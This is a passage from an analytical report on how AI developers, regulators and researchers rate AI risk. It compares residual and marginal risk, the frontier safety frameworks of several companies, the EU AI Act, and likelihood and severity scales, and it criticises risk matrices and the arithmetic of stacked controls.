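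The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. For each threat, the report must analyse "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", or residual risk. It must also give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and any plans that depend on it.

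A Risk Report describes the safeguards as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic commits to keeping its practices consistent with that description or reporting noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. Without this commitment, readers would have no reason to think the residual rating still applied a month later.

The criterion for going ahead has changed more than the rating. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, which implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It now weighs risks against benefits, and has turned its most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. At each of the thresholds above, it recommends that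 developers make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but it does not commit to doing so alone.

One of Anthropic's reasons for the new policy is relevant to theoretical ratings in general. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could lead to very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive to avoid that finding. Separating the finding from those consequences reduces both that incentive and the effect of an honest finding. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, expect that if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a report, the reaction would be weaker than if it broke a promise to pause. On balance they prefer the new policy, because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

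### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic's other reason was competition. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. This is an argument about marginal risk because it compares a model with its competitors, whereas residual risk doesn't take other companies' systems into account.

The figures can differ widely. In the earlier example of a filtered public service, 10 of 2,000 attempts a year succeed. Suppose 49 other companies run similar services, each with 10 successes a year, and that 8 of the 10 people who succeed with this model would otherwise have succeeded with a competitor's model.

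| Figure | Successful attempts per year |
|---|---|
| This model's theoretical risk | 2,000 |
| This model's residual risk | 10 |
| This model's marginal risk | 2 |
| Industry-wide risk from all 50 models | 500 |

There is a good case for using the marginal figure if the rating is meant to inform the decision whether to offer this service. That decision changes 2 of the successful attempts, and the other 8 happen either way. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for residual risk has to explain why it should apply only to the developer's own controls.

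The marginal figure depends on other companies' safeguards. If a competitor removes its filter, all 10 attackers may be able to switch to that company's model, which would reduce this model's marginal risk to zero without making it any safer. If every attacker could easily switch, all 50 companies could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero while 500 attempts still succeeded each year. Their residual figures would add up to those 500 attempts.

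A marginal estimate also requires knowledge of competitors' models and safeguards, which they have reasons to keep secret. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to conclude that the increase in risk is small. Williams and Freund raised this problem about Anthropic's old policy, which had a clause allowing weaker safeguards if competitors' were weaker. In the first version, from 2023, the clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version widened it to any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

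Anthropic now handles such arguments through disclosure and approval. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because of a marginal argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors, how the comparison with them affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must explicitly approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

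The policy has no test for what counts as a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority the rule is meant to limit, decides what the policy means when it is unclear. The board and the trust receive every Risk Report after it is approved, so they could object if they thought the officer was wrong.

Anthropic also uses "absolute" in two senses. In its rules for assessing each threat, absolute risk is the risk that remains from its own models after mitigation, which would be 10 in the example. In its rules for marginal arguments, it is the risk from AI systems like Anthropic's across the industry, which would be 500. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks even if their marginal contribution is small. Readers of that promise or of the reports have to check which sense applies. The August 2026 report covers both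 absolute and marginal risk, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

OpenAI's rule sets more substantive conditions and fewer procedural ones. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only after rigorously confirming the facts. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to a careless competitor's level. Safeguards could still decline gradually across the industry, because each company could stay slightly ahead of a competitor whose own safeguards were weakening.

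Both companies have protected some of their capability thresholds from this effect by fixing the date of the comparison. OpenAI asks how much more a model helps a novice than the tools available in 2021, and for its novel weapons threshold Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that crosses such a threshold doesn't drop back below it when a competitor releases a similar model.

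### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) comes closest to the vocabulary of ordinary risk management. Under it, the company identifies risks, assesses the inherent risk, applies mitigations, assesses the residual risk and then decides whether to accept the risk. The assessments centre on Critical Capability Levels, which mark the abilities that call for the strictest treatment. In April the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas.

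Google DeepMind decides whether to accept a risk through a safety case review. It requires one before releasing a model that has reached certain critical levels and, since September 2025, also before large-scale internal use, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The safety case must show that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new capability levels but criticises the governance section as thin, with much left to internal judgement and little accountability to outsiders.

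Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* is one of twelve company policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The February 2025 version of Meta's framework rated risk as moderate, high or critical by how much a model would help someone carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. Meta would release a model only if the risk was moderate. If the risk was high, Meta would keep the model internal and try to reduce the risk, and if it was critical, Meta would stop development.

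Meta's version mixed the two kinds of rating in one scale. A model counted as critical if it would uniquely enable one of the scenarios and Meta could not mitigate that risk in the planned deployment. The mitigation condition makes this a residual rating. "Uniquely" adds a marginal test, because a model that only matched existing tools would not qualify.

| Framework | Before controls | After controls | Criterion for release | Who decides |
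|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Score from low to critical | Score on the same scale | Medium or below | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse |
| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical capability | Residual risk, with no scale | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | As in 2023, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Capability or usage thresholds | Leftover risk for each threat and overall | Benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes board and trust |
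| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Inherent risk | Residual risk | Safety case shows acceptable risk | A corporate governance body |
| Meta, 2025 | Help towards a listed catastrophe | Moderate, high or critical | Moderate | Meta's leadership |

Only OpenAI's abandoned framework and Meta's, among those in the table, have a named level that the remaining risk must not exceed. Those levels are described in words, and none of the five sets a maximum probability of a given harm.

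### What twelve frameworks leave undefined

The same gap appears across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. The researchers looked for a probability and a severity, but mostly found words like "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. They say a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it. They add that if the company later accepts more risk, nobody can point to a stated limit that it has moved.

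The study also describes how a tolerance should connect to the tests. A company picks one indicator of the danger and another of how well the controls work, then sets paired thresholds, so that if the danger reaches a given level, the controls must reach a corresponding one. For the database agent, the pair might be "if the agent issues a destructive command in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, reviewers must stop at least 90% of them and backups must restore 95% of the rest". The company must then show that meeting these requirements keeps the residual risk within the tolerance. In this example, the expected loss is $50,000, which would be within a tolerance of $100,000 a year. AI companies' frameworks tend to include danger thresholds and some version of the control requirements, but no tolerance from which to derive them.

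A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 51%, so existing practices could close much of the shortfall. The exception is risk analysis and evaluation, where the same exercise yields only 28%, compared with 75% for governance. Companies can copy governance structures such as audit committees from banks, but nobody has yet shown them how to calculate the probability that a new model contributes to a pandemic. A precise risk tolerance would be of limited use to a company that couldn't tell whether it was meeting it.

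That is a reason for caution about numerical limits, but not for having no limit at all. The researchers would have accepted measurable conditions stated in words. They also found governance weak in practice. Only Anthropic described a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most of these companies have nobody independent to apply the limit, which makes leaving it undefined more worrying.

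A low score partly measures distance from the researchers' own proposal, because they work at SaferAI and their benchmark builds on a risk management framework that people at SaferAI helped write. They assessed companies' written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework, which removed a commitment about acceptable risk and added regular reports on risk.

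### European law

The EU AI Act also uses both kinds of rating, but separates them more than the companies do. It classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and treats other uses as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and safety functions in regulated products. For chatbots and some other systems, it imposes duties to inform users. It imposes few or no duties for most of the rest.

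A system's class does not depend on how well its provider controls it. Software that profiles and ranks job applicants is high-risk even if experienced recruiters check every ranking and auditors test it for bias each month. Under the tier scheme that Caputo and colleagues discuss, the provider could reach a lower tier by adding checks. A system for a listed use is not high-risk if it does only a minor or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but this exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

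Providers rate residual risk after the system's class is settled. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process, and under Article 9(5) their measures must leave a residual risk that they judge acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. For the recruitment software, the provider would have to judge the risk of discrimination and, say, the risk of losing applications separately, and then the two together. A small risk of losing applications couldn't make up for a large risk of discrimination, because each risk must be acceptable on its own.

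As in the proposal to record both ratings, the class determines how much scrutiny a system gets, and the residual risk determines whether the provider has done enough. A high-risk system can therefore be lawful and have a low residual risk, so the label alone is not a reason for alarm. But the Act doesn't say how much residual risk is acceptable, and the provider is the first to judge its own system. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

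The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because people can use them for many different tasks, and a class based on use would not fit them. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies by their capabilities. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Safeguards don't take a model out of this group.

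Developers of these models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Its safety chapter includes a step for deciding whether risks are acceptable, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet it. A developer that signs must define measurable tiers for the main systemic risks, based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it must allow a safety margin. It can go ahead only if the risks are acceptable both individually and together.

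Unlike Article 9(5), the code thus makes developers state and justify a criterion, but it leaves the content to them. METR has published a template for the document that the code requires, with headings for risk tiers and the other steps. A developer could fill in every heading and still accept too much risk, and METR (2025) warns users that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

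### Holding companies to their own criterion

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. This gives a company's own criterion legal force, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

This law is easier to enforce when the developer's criterion is exact. If a developer promised that no more than 1 in 200 attempts at misuse would succeed, the filtered public service would comply, since 10 of 2,000 attempts succeeded. An eleventh success would break the promise, and a regulator with access to the data could prove it. If the developer promised only to keep the risk "acceptable", the regulator would have to show that 11 successes were unacceptable, and the developer could reply that it had judged that risk acceptable.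 The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their criteria vague, unless regulators or customers insist on more exact ones.

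## Likelihood and severity scales

A company that wants to promise something more exact than "acceptable" risk needs a rating scale. On most risk scales, the assessor chooses a likelihood level and a severity level, then combines them into one rating using a formula or a table. An error in either level carries over into the rating, and combining them can introduce further errors.

### What a level has to define

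The database agent permanently loses data about once in twenty years, and each loss costs $1 million. An assessor can call that "rare" or "severe" only after the scale defines those words and specifies the event, the period, and the number of people or systems it covers.

One system can produce many events with different likelihoods. The agent is almost certain to issue at least one destructive command this year, but the chance that the company permanently loses data is just under 5%. An assessor could honestly report either as "the likelihood".

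The period matters about as much. Over five years, the chance of at least one permanent loss rises to 22%.

The number of systems exposed has the same effect. If ten companies run identical agents, the chance that at least one of them loses data this year is 39%, the same as for one agent over ten years. A regulator responsible for all ten and a manager responsible for one will choose different likelihood levels even if they agree on every fact. For severity, the number of people exposed matters too, because 1,000 people harmed could be everyone who uses a small service or a tiny share of a large one's users.

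Each level also needs an anchor, a description or example that fixes its meaning. With a good anchor, two assessors who agree on the facts will choose the same level. "More than 20 deaths" is a good anchor, but "serious harm" is too open to interpretation. If a scale covers several kinds of harm, those at the same level should be about equally bad, so that a level 3 loss of money is about as bad as a level 3 loss of life. Measurement can't settle which harms are equally bad, so the scale's designers have to make a value judgement.

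### Words, bands and probabilities

Word scales are quick to use and can cover harms that nobody knows how to count, such as a loss of public trust. Their main weakness is that people attach very different probabilities to a word like "unlikely".

Order-of-magnitude bands replace verbal ratings with numerical ranges, each typically ten times as high as the one before. The assessor only has to decide whether a probability lies between, say, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends bands for events without precedent, because an exact probability would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

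With full probability estimates, an assessor puts a number on each possible outcome. This method keeps the most information, since a single level cannot express a judgment like "probably harmless, with a 5% chance of disaster". It also requires the most evidence, and a figure as precise as 3.7% can look like a measurement even when it is a guess.

Caputo and colleagues would use numbers wherever the modelling supports them. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate because organisations already report incidents and AI will probably cause small attacks before large ones, which gives modellers a chance to check their estimates. They think the severity of losing control of an AI system is much harder to estimate, since the possible outcomes vary so widely. Damage to fundamental rights, they think, may be impossible to quantify. For risks like these, they suggest writing out a harmful scenario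 in advance. The full scenario defines the top tier, and partial versions define the lower ones. The scale still uses words, but assessors can compare events with a written scenario instead of an adjective.

### The Australian government's word scale

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency says government agencies have until 15 December 2026 to start assessing the impact of AI uses covered by national policy. Its assessment tool has eight categories of risk, including discrimination, privacy and security. For each category, the assessor chooses a likelihood and a consequence, then reads the risk rating from a matrix.

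The Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, from the 2024 pilot version of the tool, assigns percentages to the likelihood levels. The table below combines these percentages with the matrix from an earlier policy page, the agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*.

| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
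| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (under 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

The pilot defined likelihood in percentages, but the only period it gave was the "foreseeable future", so the rating can depend on how far ahead an agency looks. Suppose a government agency runs the database agent, with human approval and backups as standard practice, and considers a $1 million loss moderate. The loss is "rare" over one year, which makes the rating low, but "unlikely" over five years, which makes it medium. When every rating is low, the assessment can end there with an officer's approval, but a single medium rating requires a full assessment with eight more sections.

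The consequence levels in the current tool, set out in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*, are entirely in words. For harm to people, businesses or the environment, they run as follows:

- **Insignificant:** glitches that do no real harm.
- **Minor:** isolated incidents that mildly affect the public, and manageable costs for businesses.
- **Moderate:** noticeable effects on the public, and losses that make businesses less competitive.
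- **Major:** significant and possibly lasting harm to the public, and layoffs.
- **Severe:** widespread and profound harm, bankruptcies and irreversible damage to ecosystems.

A loss of $1 million could be minor for a large bank and severe for a small charity. For access to public services, problems are moderate if they affect a "modest number of users" and severe if they affect a majority. Locking out 120 people would therefore be severe in a programme with 200 users, while locking out 100,000 might be only moderate in one with 10 million. One of the few anchors that everyone would read the same way is in the reputation category, where severe consequences include a minister saying they have lost confidence in the agency.

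Some of the consequence anchors also describe controls. For example, discrimination counts as insignificant if staff find and fix problems before they cause harm. An assessor who expects staff to do so will choose a lower consequence, and may count the same work again when estimating how far the controls reduce the risk.

The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, and the Digital Transformation Agency tells assessors who are unsure between two ratings to choose the higher one. Using the highest rating means that seven low ratings can't offset a high one, but a system with eight medium risks gets the same overall rating as a system with only one.

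### Order-of-magnitude bands in PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment adapted their "PRA for AI" framework from probabilistic risk assessment. Nuclear engineers use this method to estimate the chance of reactor core damage by working out which sequences of failures could cause it.

An AI risk assessor writes each scenario as a chain of steps and estimates the chance of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that someone then misuses it, and a 10% chance that the misuse causes mass harm. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%.

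The assessor then looks up the likelihood level. Level 8 covers chances of 1 in 10 or more, level 7 covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and each level below is ten times less likely, down to level 1, which covers 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. A chance of 0.9% falls in level 6. Severity has six levels:

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
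| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The 9/11 attacks |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

Other columns cover unemployment, environmental damage, social disruption and international conflict. A final table turns each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Wisakanto and colleagues built the framework to assess harm to society, so the database agent's $1 million loss is too small to reach even severity level 1.

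These anchors are much more precise than the Australian ones, so two assessors who expect 1,000 deaths will both choose level 3. The table also shows the designers' value judgements. At four of the six levels, they equate one death with $10 million of damage. At level 4 the rate is only $1 million per death, probably because the $40 billion figure is missing a zero. The unemployment column probably contains another misprint, since level 5 starts at 15,000 people out of work and level 4 at 12 million.

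Some of the likelihood examples are in the wrong band. The table lists seven heads in a row as an example of level 7, but the chance of this is 1 in 128, which belongs in level 6. Four of a kind (about 1 in 4,000) and a straight flush (about 1 in 72,000) seem to be swapped, since the straight flush is less likely but appears one level higher. An assessor who relied on the examples would choose a different level from one who relied on the odds. The workbook containing the scale was still an alpha version, and errors like these are easy to correct.

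A gap at the bottom of the scale is more serious. Level 1 stops at 1 in 100 million, and level 0 covers only chances below 1 in a trillion. A one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction therefore has no likelihood level. The risk level is 6 out of 9 if the assessor rounds up to level 1, but 0 if the assessor rounds down.

The framework also defines the odds in two ways. Its instructions tell assessors to estimate the chance of an outcome within a stated period, such as one year or five, but the note on the likelihood table describes the odds as the chance per attempt. The database agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of issuing a destructive command on each task, which is on the border between levels 5 and 6, but it is nearly certain to issue at least one within the year, which is level 8.

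Assessors have to record which safeguards they assume and whether the developer has already installed them, so that readers can tell whether a rating describes the actual residual risk or the risk expected once planned safeguards are in place.

### A survey that spreads probability across levels

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed AI experts on 24 risks from AI. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

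| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
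| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

The full scale covers ten types of harm, and an outcome gets the highest level it reaches on any of them. The levels don't match well across types of harm. Election interference is at the same level as a loss of $10,000, though many people would consider it far worse. The financial scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion, because the researchers raised the lower limit for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test and left the level below unchanged. They raised the limit because estimates of the yearly damage from some risks already exceeded it.

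The survey had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw the range of answers and the anonymous reasons behind them, and could revise their own answers. This process, called the Delphi method, helps separate real disagreement from misunderstanding. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

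The experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the risks they rated most severe.

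| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five risks were still above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

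These numbers are large partly because catastrophe is defined broadly. The 21.5% chance of catastrophe includes the chance of $100 billion in losses or a worldwide loss of privacy, as well as of a million deaths. The risks also overlap, so adding up the 24 figures would count some disasters twice. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts may also have been more worried than most. Some had volunteered, and in earlier research specialists often gave extreme outcomes a higher probability than people with a record of accurate forecasting did.

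The scenarios correspond only roughly to theoretical and residual risk. The business-as-usual scenario includes every safeguard already in use, so it resembles the Australian definition of inherent risk. The mitigation scenario is a forecast of residual risk, but the question didn't specify any measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. The drop from 21.5% to 12% therefore reflects how much the experts expect mitigation in general to help, and a developer could not attribute it to a specific filter.

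The survey also shows how much information averaging level numbers can lose. On the 1-to-5 scale, dangerous capabilities and competition both had an average severity of 3.49, though the average chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for one and 16.6% for the other. Mitigations lowered every risk's average severity by about half a point or less, but cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by more than half. Averaging treats the step from level 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, although the first adds billions of dollars and the second adds thousands.

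### Why multiplying level numbers misleads

Many organisations combine likelihood and severity by multiplying the level numbers. These numbers are labels, so multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying the quantities they stand for, which is how expected loss is calculated.

Suppose likelihood levels 1 to 5 stand for yearly chances of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Also suppose that severity levels 1 to 5 stand for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people harmed.

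| Likelihood level | Severity level | People harmed per year, on average | Levels multiplied | Levels added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 6 | 5 |

The first three risks cause the same harm on average, but multiplying likelihood by severity gives them scores of 5, 8 and 9. The last risk causes a tenth as much harm on average as the first, yet still scores higher. Multiplication gives risks in the middle of both scales higher scores than rare disasters, which are the main concern with the most capable AI systems.

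Adding the levels works here because each step on either scale means ten times more. The expected number of people harmed per year is

10^(likelihood level − 6) × 10^(severity level − 1) = 10^(likelihood level + severity level − 7)

so two risks with the same sum have the same expected harm, and each extra point means ten times as much.

Multiplying likelihood and severity levels also distorts the value of controls. A control that makes an event ten times less likely prevents 90% of the expected harm, whatever the event's original likelihood. If each likelihood level represents a tenfold change, this control lowers the score by 20% when it moves the event from level 5 to 4, but by 50% when it moves the event from level 2 to 1.

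Adding likelihood and severity levels doesn't work when the two scales have different steps. In PRA for AI, each likelihood level is ten times the last, but the minimum death toll rises 20-fold from severity level 1 to 2 and about 140-fold from 5 to 6. A matrix can allow for such differences, which is one reason to use one instead of a formula.

### Improvements that stay inside a band

In the earlier chain, a 90% chance of the ability, a 10% chance of misuse and a 10% chance of mass harm gave a likelihood of 0.9%. If the developer adds a filter that stops 80% of the misuse, the chance of misuse falls to 2% and the likelihood of the whole scenario falls to 0.18%.

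If a filter reduces the chance of a harm from 0.9% to 0.18%, the likelihood level stays at 6 because both figures are between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If the harm would kill 100,000 people, the filter reduces expected deaths from 900 to 180, but the risk level stays at 6 out of 9. A control that reduced the chance from 1.1% to 0.9% would prevent only 200 expected deaths but would lower the risk level from 7 to 6. A developer who cares about the rating therefore has a reason to choose the weaker control.

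In the Australian pilot version, every chance below 5% is "rare", so the filter would not improve the rating there either. In the PRA for AI table, even larger improvements can leave the risk level unchanged, because neighbouring bands sometimes share a level. For a globally catastrophic harm, the risk level stays at 9 when the likelihood falls from 90% to 1.1%.

A scale can reasonably put 0.9% and 0.18% in the same band if the 0.9% estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, because the uncertainty is larger than the difference. But the effect of a control is often easier to measure than the risk it acts on. The developer may have tested the filter on thousands of requests and have good evidence that it stops 80% of them, while the chance that someone attempts an attack remains a guess. The risk is then about five times lower than it was, wherever it started, but the band doesn't show this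 reduction, which is the figure the developer knows best. The simplest remedy is to report the estimated reduction beside the level.

### Cox's critique and the defence of rough triage

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known critique of risk matrices. Most of his objections apply to the scales above.

He showed that matrices have poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different risks get the same rating. In the Australian matrix, for example, a near-certain glitch that does no real harm is a medium risk, and so is a rare event that ruins businesses and destroys ecosystems.

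Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. PRA for AI assigns risk level 9 to a 20% chance of 4 million deaths and level 8 to a 0.9% chance of 1 billion deaths. The expected number of deaths is 800,000 in the first case and 9 million in the second.

Cox found that such errors can be systematic when the more likely hazards are less severe. For example, a simple matrix might split likelihood at 50% and loss at $500,000. A hazard is low if both values are below the split, medium if one is above it, and high if both are. A 10% chance of losing $650,000 is a medium risk with an expected loss of $65,000, while a 40% chance of losing $350,000 is a low risk with an expected loss of $140,000. If likelihood falls steadily as loss rises across all the hazards, every low risk can be larger than every medium one. A manager would then do better by choosing at random, and Cox called such matrices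 "worse than useless". AI harms may well follow a similar pattern, since small errors are common and disasters are rare.

Another objection is that a rating leaves out what a control costs and how much harm it would prevent, so a manager who funds the highest-rated risks first can waste money. Cox also argued that severity levels can't be objective when the consequences are uncertain. If an attack would probably harm nobody but might kill thousands, one assessor will rate the likely result and another the worst case. The survey avoided this problem by letting experts divide their points among severity levels, but a matrix allows only one level per risk.

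People who defend matrices reply that they are meant for quickly sorting a long list of risks into those that need attention now and those that can wait. A matrix needs little data, anyone can read it, and it makes a team discuss both likelihood and severity. Ranking errors matter less if a more careful assessment follows. Cox himself advised caution and a clear explanation of the judgements built into the table, rather than a ban.

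He also set minimum conditions for a useful matrix, including that every risk in the top category should be larger than every risk in the bottom category. So no top cell can share an edge with a bottom cell, because two risks on either side of that edge could be almost identical. The Australian matrix meets this edge requirement, since a medium cell always separates low from high.

It also suits triage because a risk with major or severe consequences is rated at least medium even when it is rare, so it always goes on to a full assessment. An assessor who badly underestimates the likelihood of such a harm can't end the process early, though one who underestimates its severity can. Overestimating a risk usually leads only to some unnecessary paperwork.

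This defence is weaker when the rating decides whether a company may release a model, because no more careful assessment follows. A wrong rating then means that the company releases a system it should have held back or holds back one it could have released. Caputo and colleagues propose matrices for sorting AI systems into tiers, but they want each category to be backed by numbers. In their illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. To apply such a rule, an assessor needs evidence that can distinguish 1% from 5%, which a matrix can't supply.

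### Telling catastrophes apart

Scales usually have a last boundary, and everything beyond it gets the same level. The two numerical scales set that boundary at very different points.

| Deaths | PRA for AI | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3. Severe | 4. Severe |
| 500,000 | 4. Devastating | 4. Severe |
| 2 million | 4. Devastating | 5. Catastrophic |
| 50 million | 5. Extreme | 5. Catastrophic |
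| 1 billion | 6. Globally catastrophic | 5. Catastrophic |
| Everyone | 6. Globally catastrophic | 5. Catastrophic |

On the survey's scale, 2 million deaths and the death of everyone get the same severity rating. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is even coarser, since its single category of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

A severity scale with a low top level can't show the benefit of controls that limit the size of a disaster. Suppose better monitoring would let health authorities contain an engineered epidemic after 2 million deaths instead of 1 billion. The severity rating would fall by two levels under PRA for AI but stay at 5 on the survey's scale. An organisation relying on the survey's scale could conclude that the monitoring was worthless.

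More levels at the top of the severity scale would help only if assessors could tell them apart. Estimates of very large harms depend on things nobody has observed, such as how a society would respond to losing its power grid and its hospitals at once. An assessor who can't say whether an event would kill 2 million people or 50 million gains little from having a separate level for each. Assessors can express that doubt better by dividing points among the levels, as the experts did, than by choosing one.

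The hardest question is whether human extinction needs its own level. PRA for AI puts it in the same level as any event that kills at least 500 million people. This is reasonable if levels are judged by the number of deaths, because the world's population is only about 16 times 500 million, and the ratio between any two neighbouring levels on that scale is larger. But the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because extinction would also prevent all later generations. Anyone who accepts his argument needs a separate level for extinction, and an anchor based on deaths alone can't provide one.

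An assessor can avoid a top level by reporting the chance of exceeding several sizes of harm, such as 1,000, 1 million and 1 billion deaths. Engineers who assess dams chart risks this way. A company could then set a limit for each size, with stricter limits for larger harms. An assessor could eventually check the figures for the database agent against years of records, but there are no such records for the largest AI harms, so those figures would depend heavily on how much the assessor trusts the controls.

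## How much credit a control earns

The simplest way to turn a theoretical rate into a residual one is to multiply it by the failure rate of each control:

residual rate = theoretical rate × failure rate of control 1 × failure rate of control 2 × …

A control's failure rate is the share of harmful events it lets through. For the database agent, with its reviewers and backups, the formula gives 10 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.05 unrecovered losses a year.

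This formula can easily produce a very small number. Four mediocre controls that each miss 10% of attempts would together let through only 1 in 10,000. Developers do typically use several overlapping safeguards, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

The formula assumes that controls fail independently, that every harmful event passes through every control, and that controls keep working as well as they did in tests. When one of these assumptions is wrong, the actual risk is usually higher than the estimate.

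### When controls fail together

Suppose one fault disables both of the database company's controls in 1% of cases. For example, the agent might sometimes run under an administrator's account that needs no approval and can also delete backups. The expected number of unrecovered losses per year is then

10 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15

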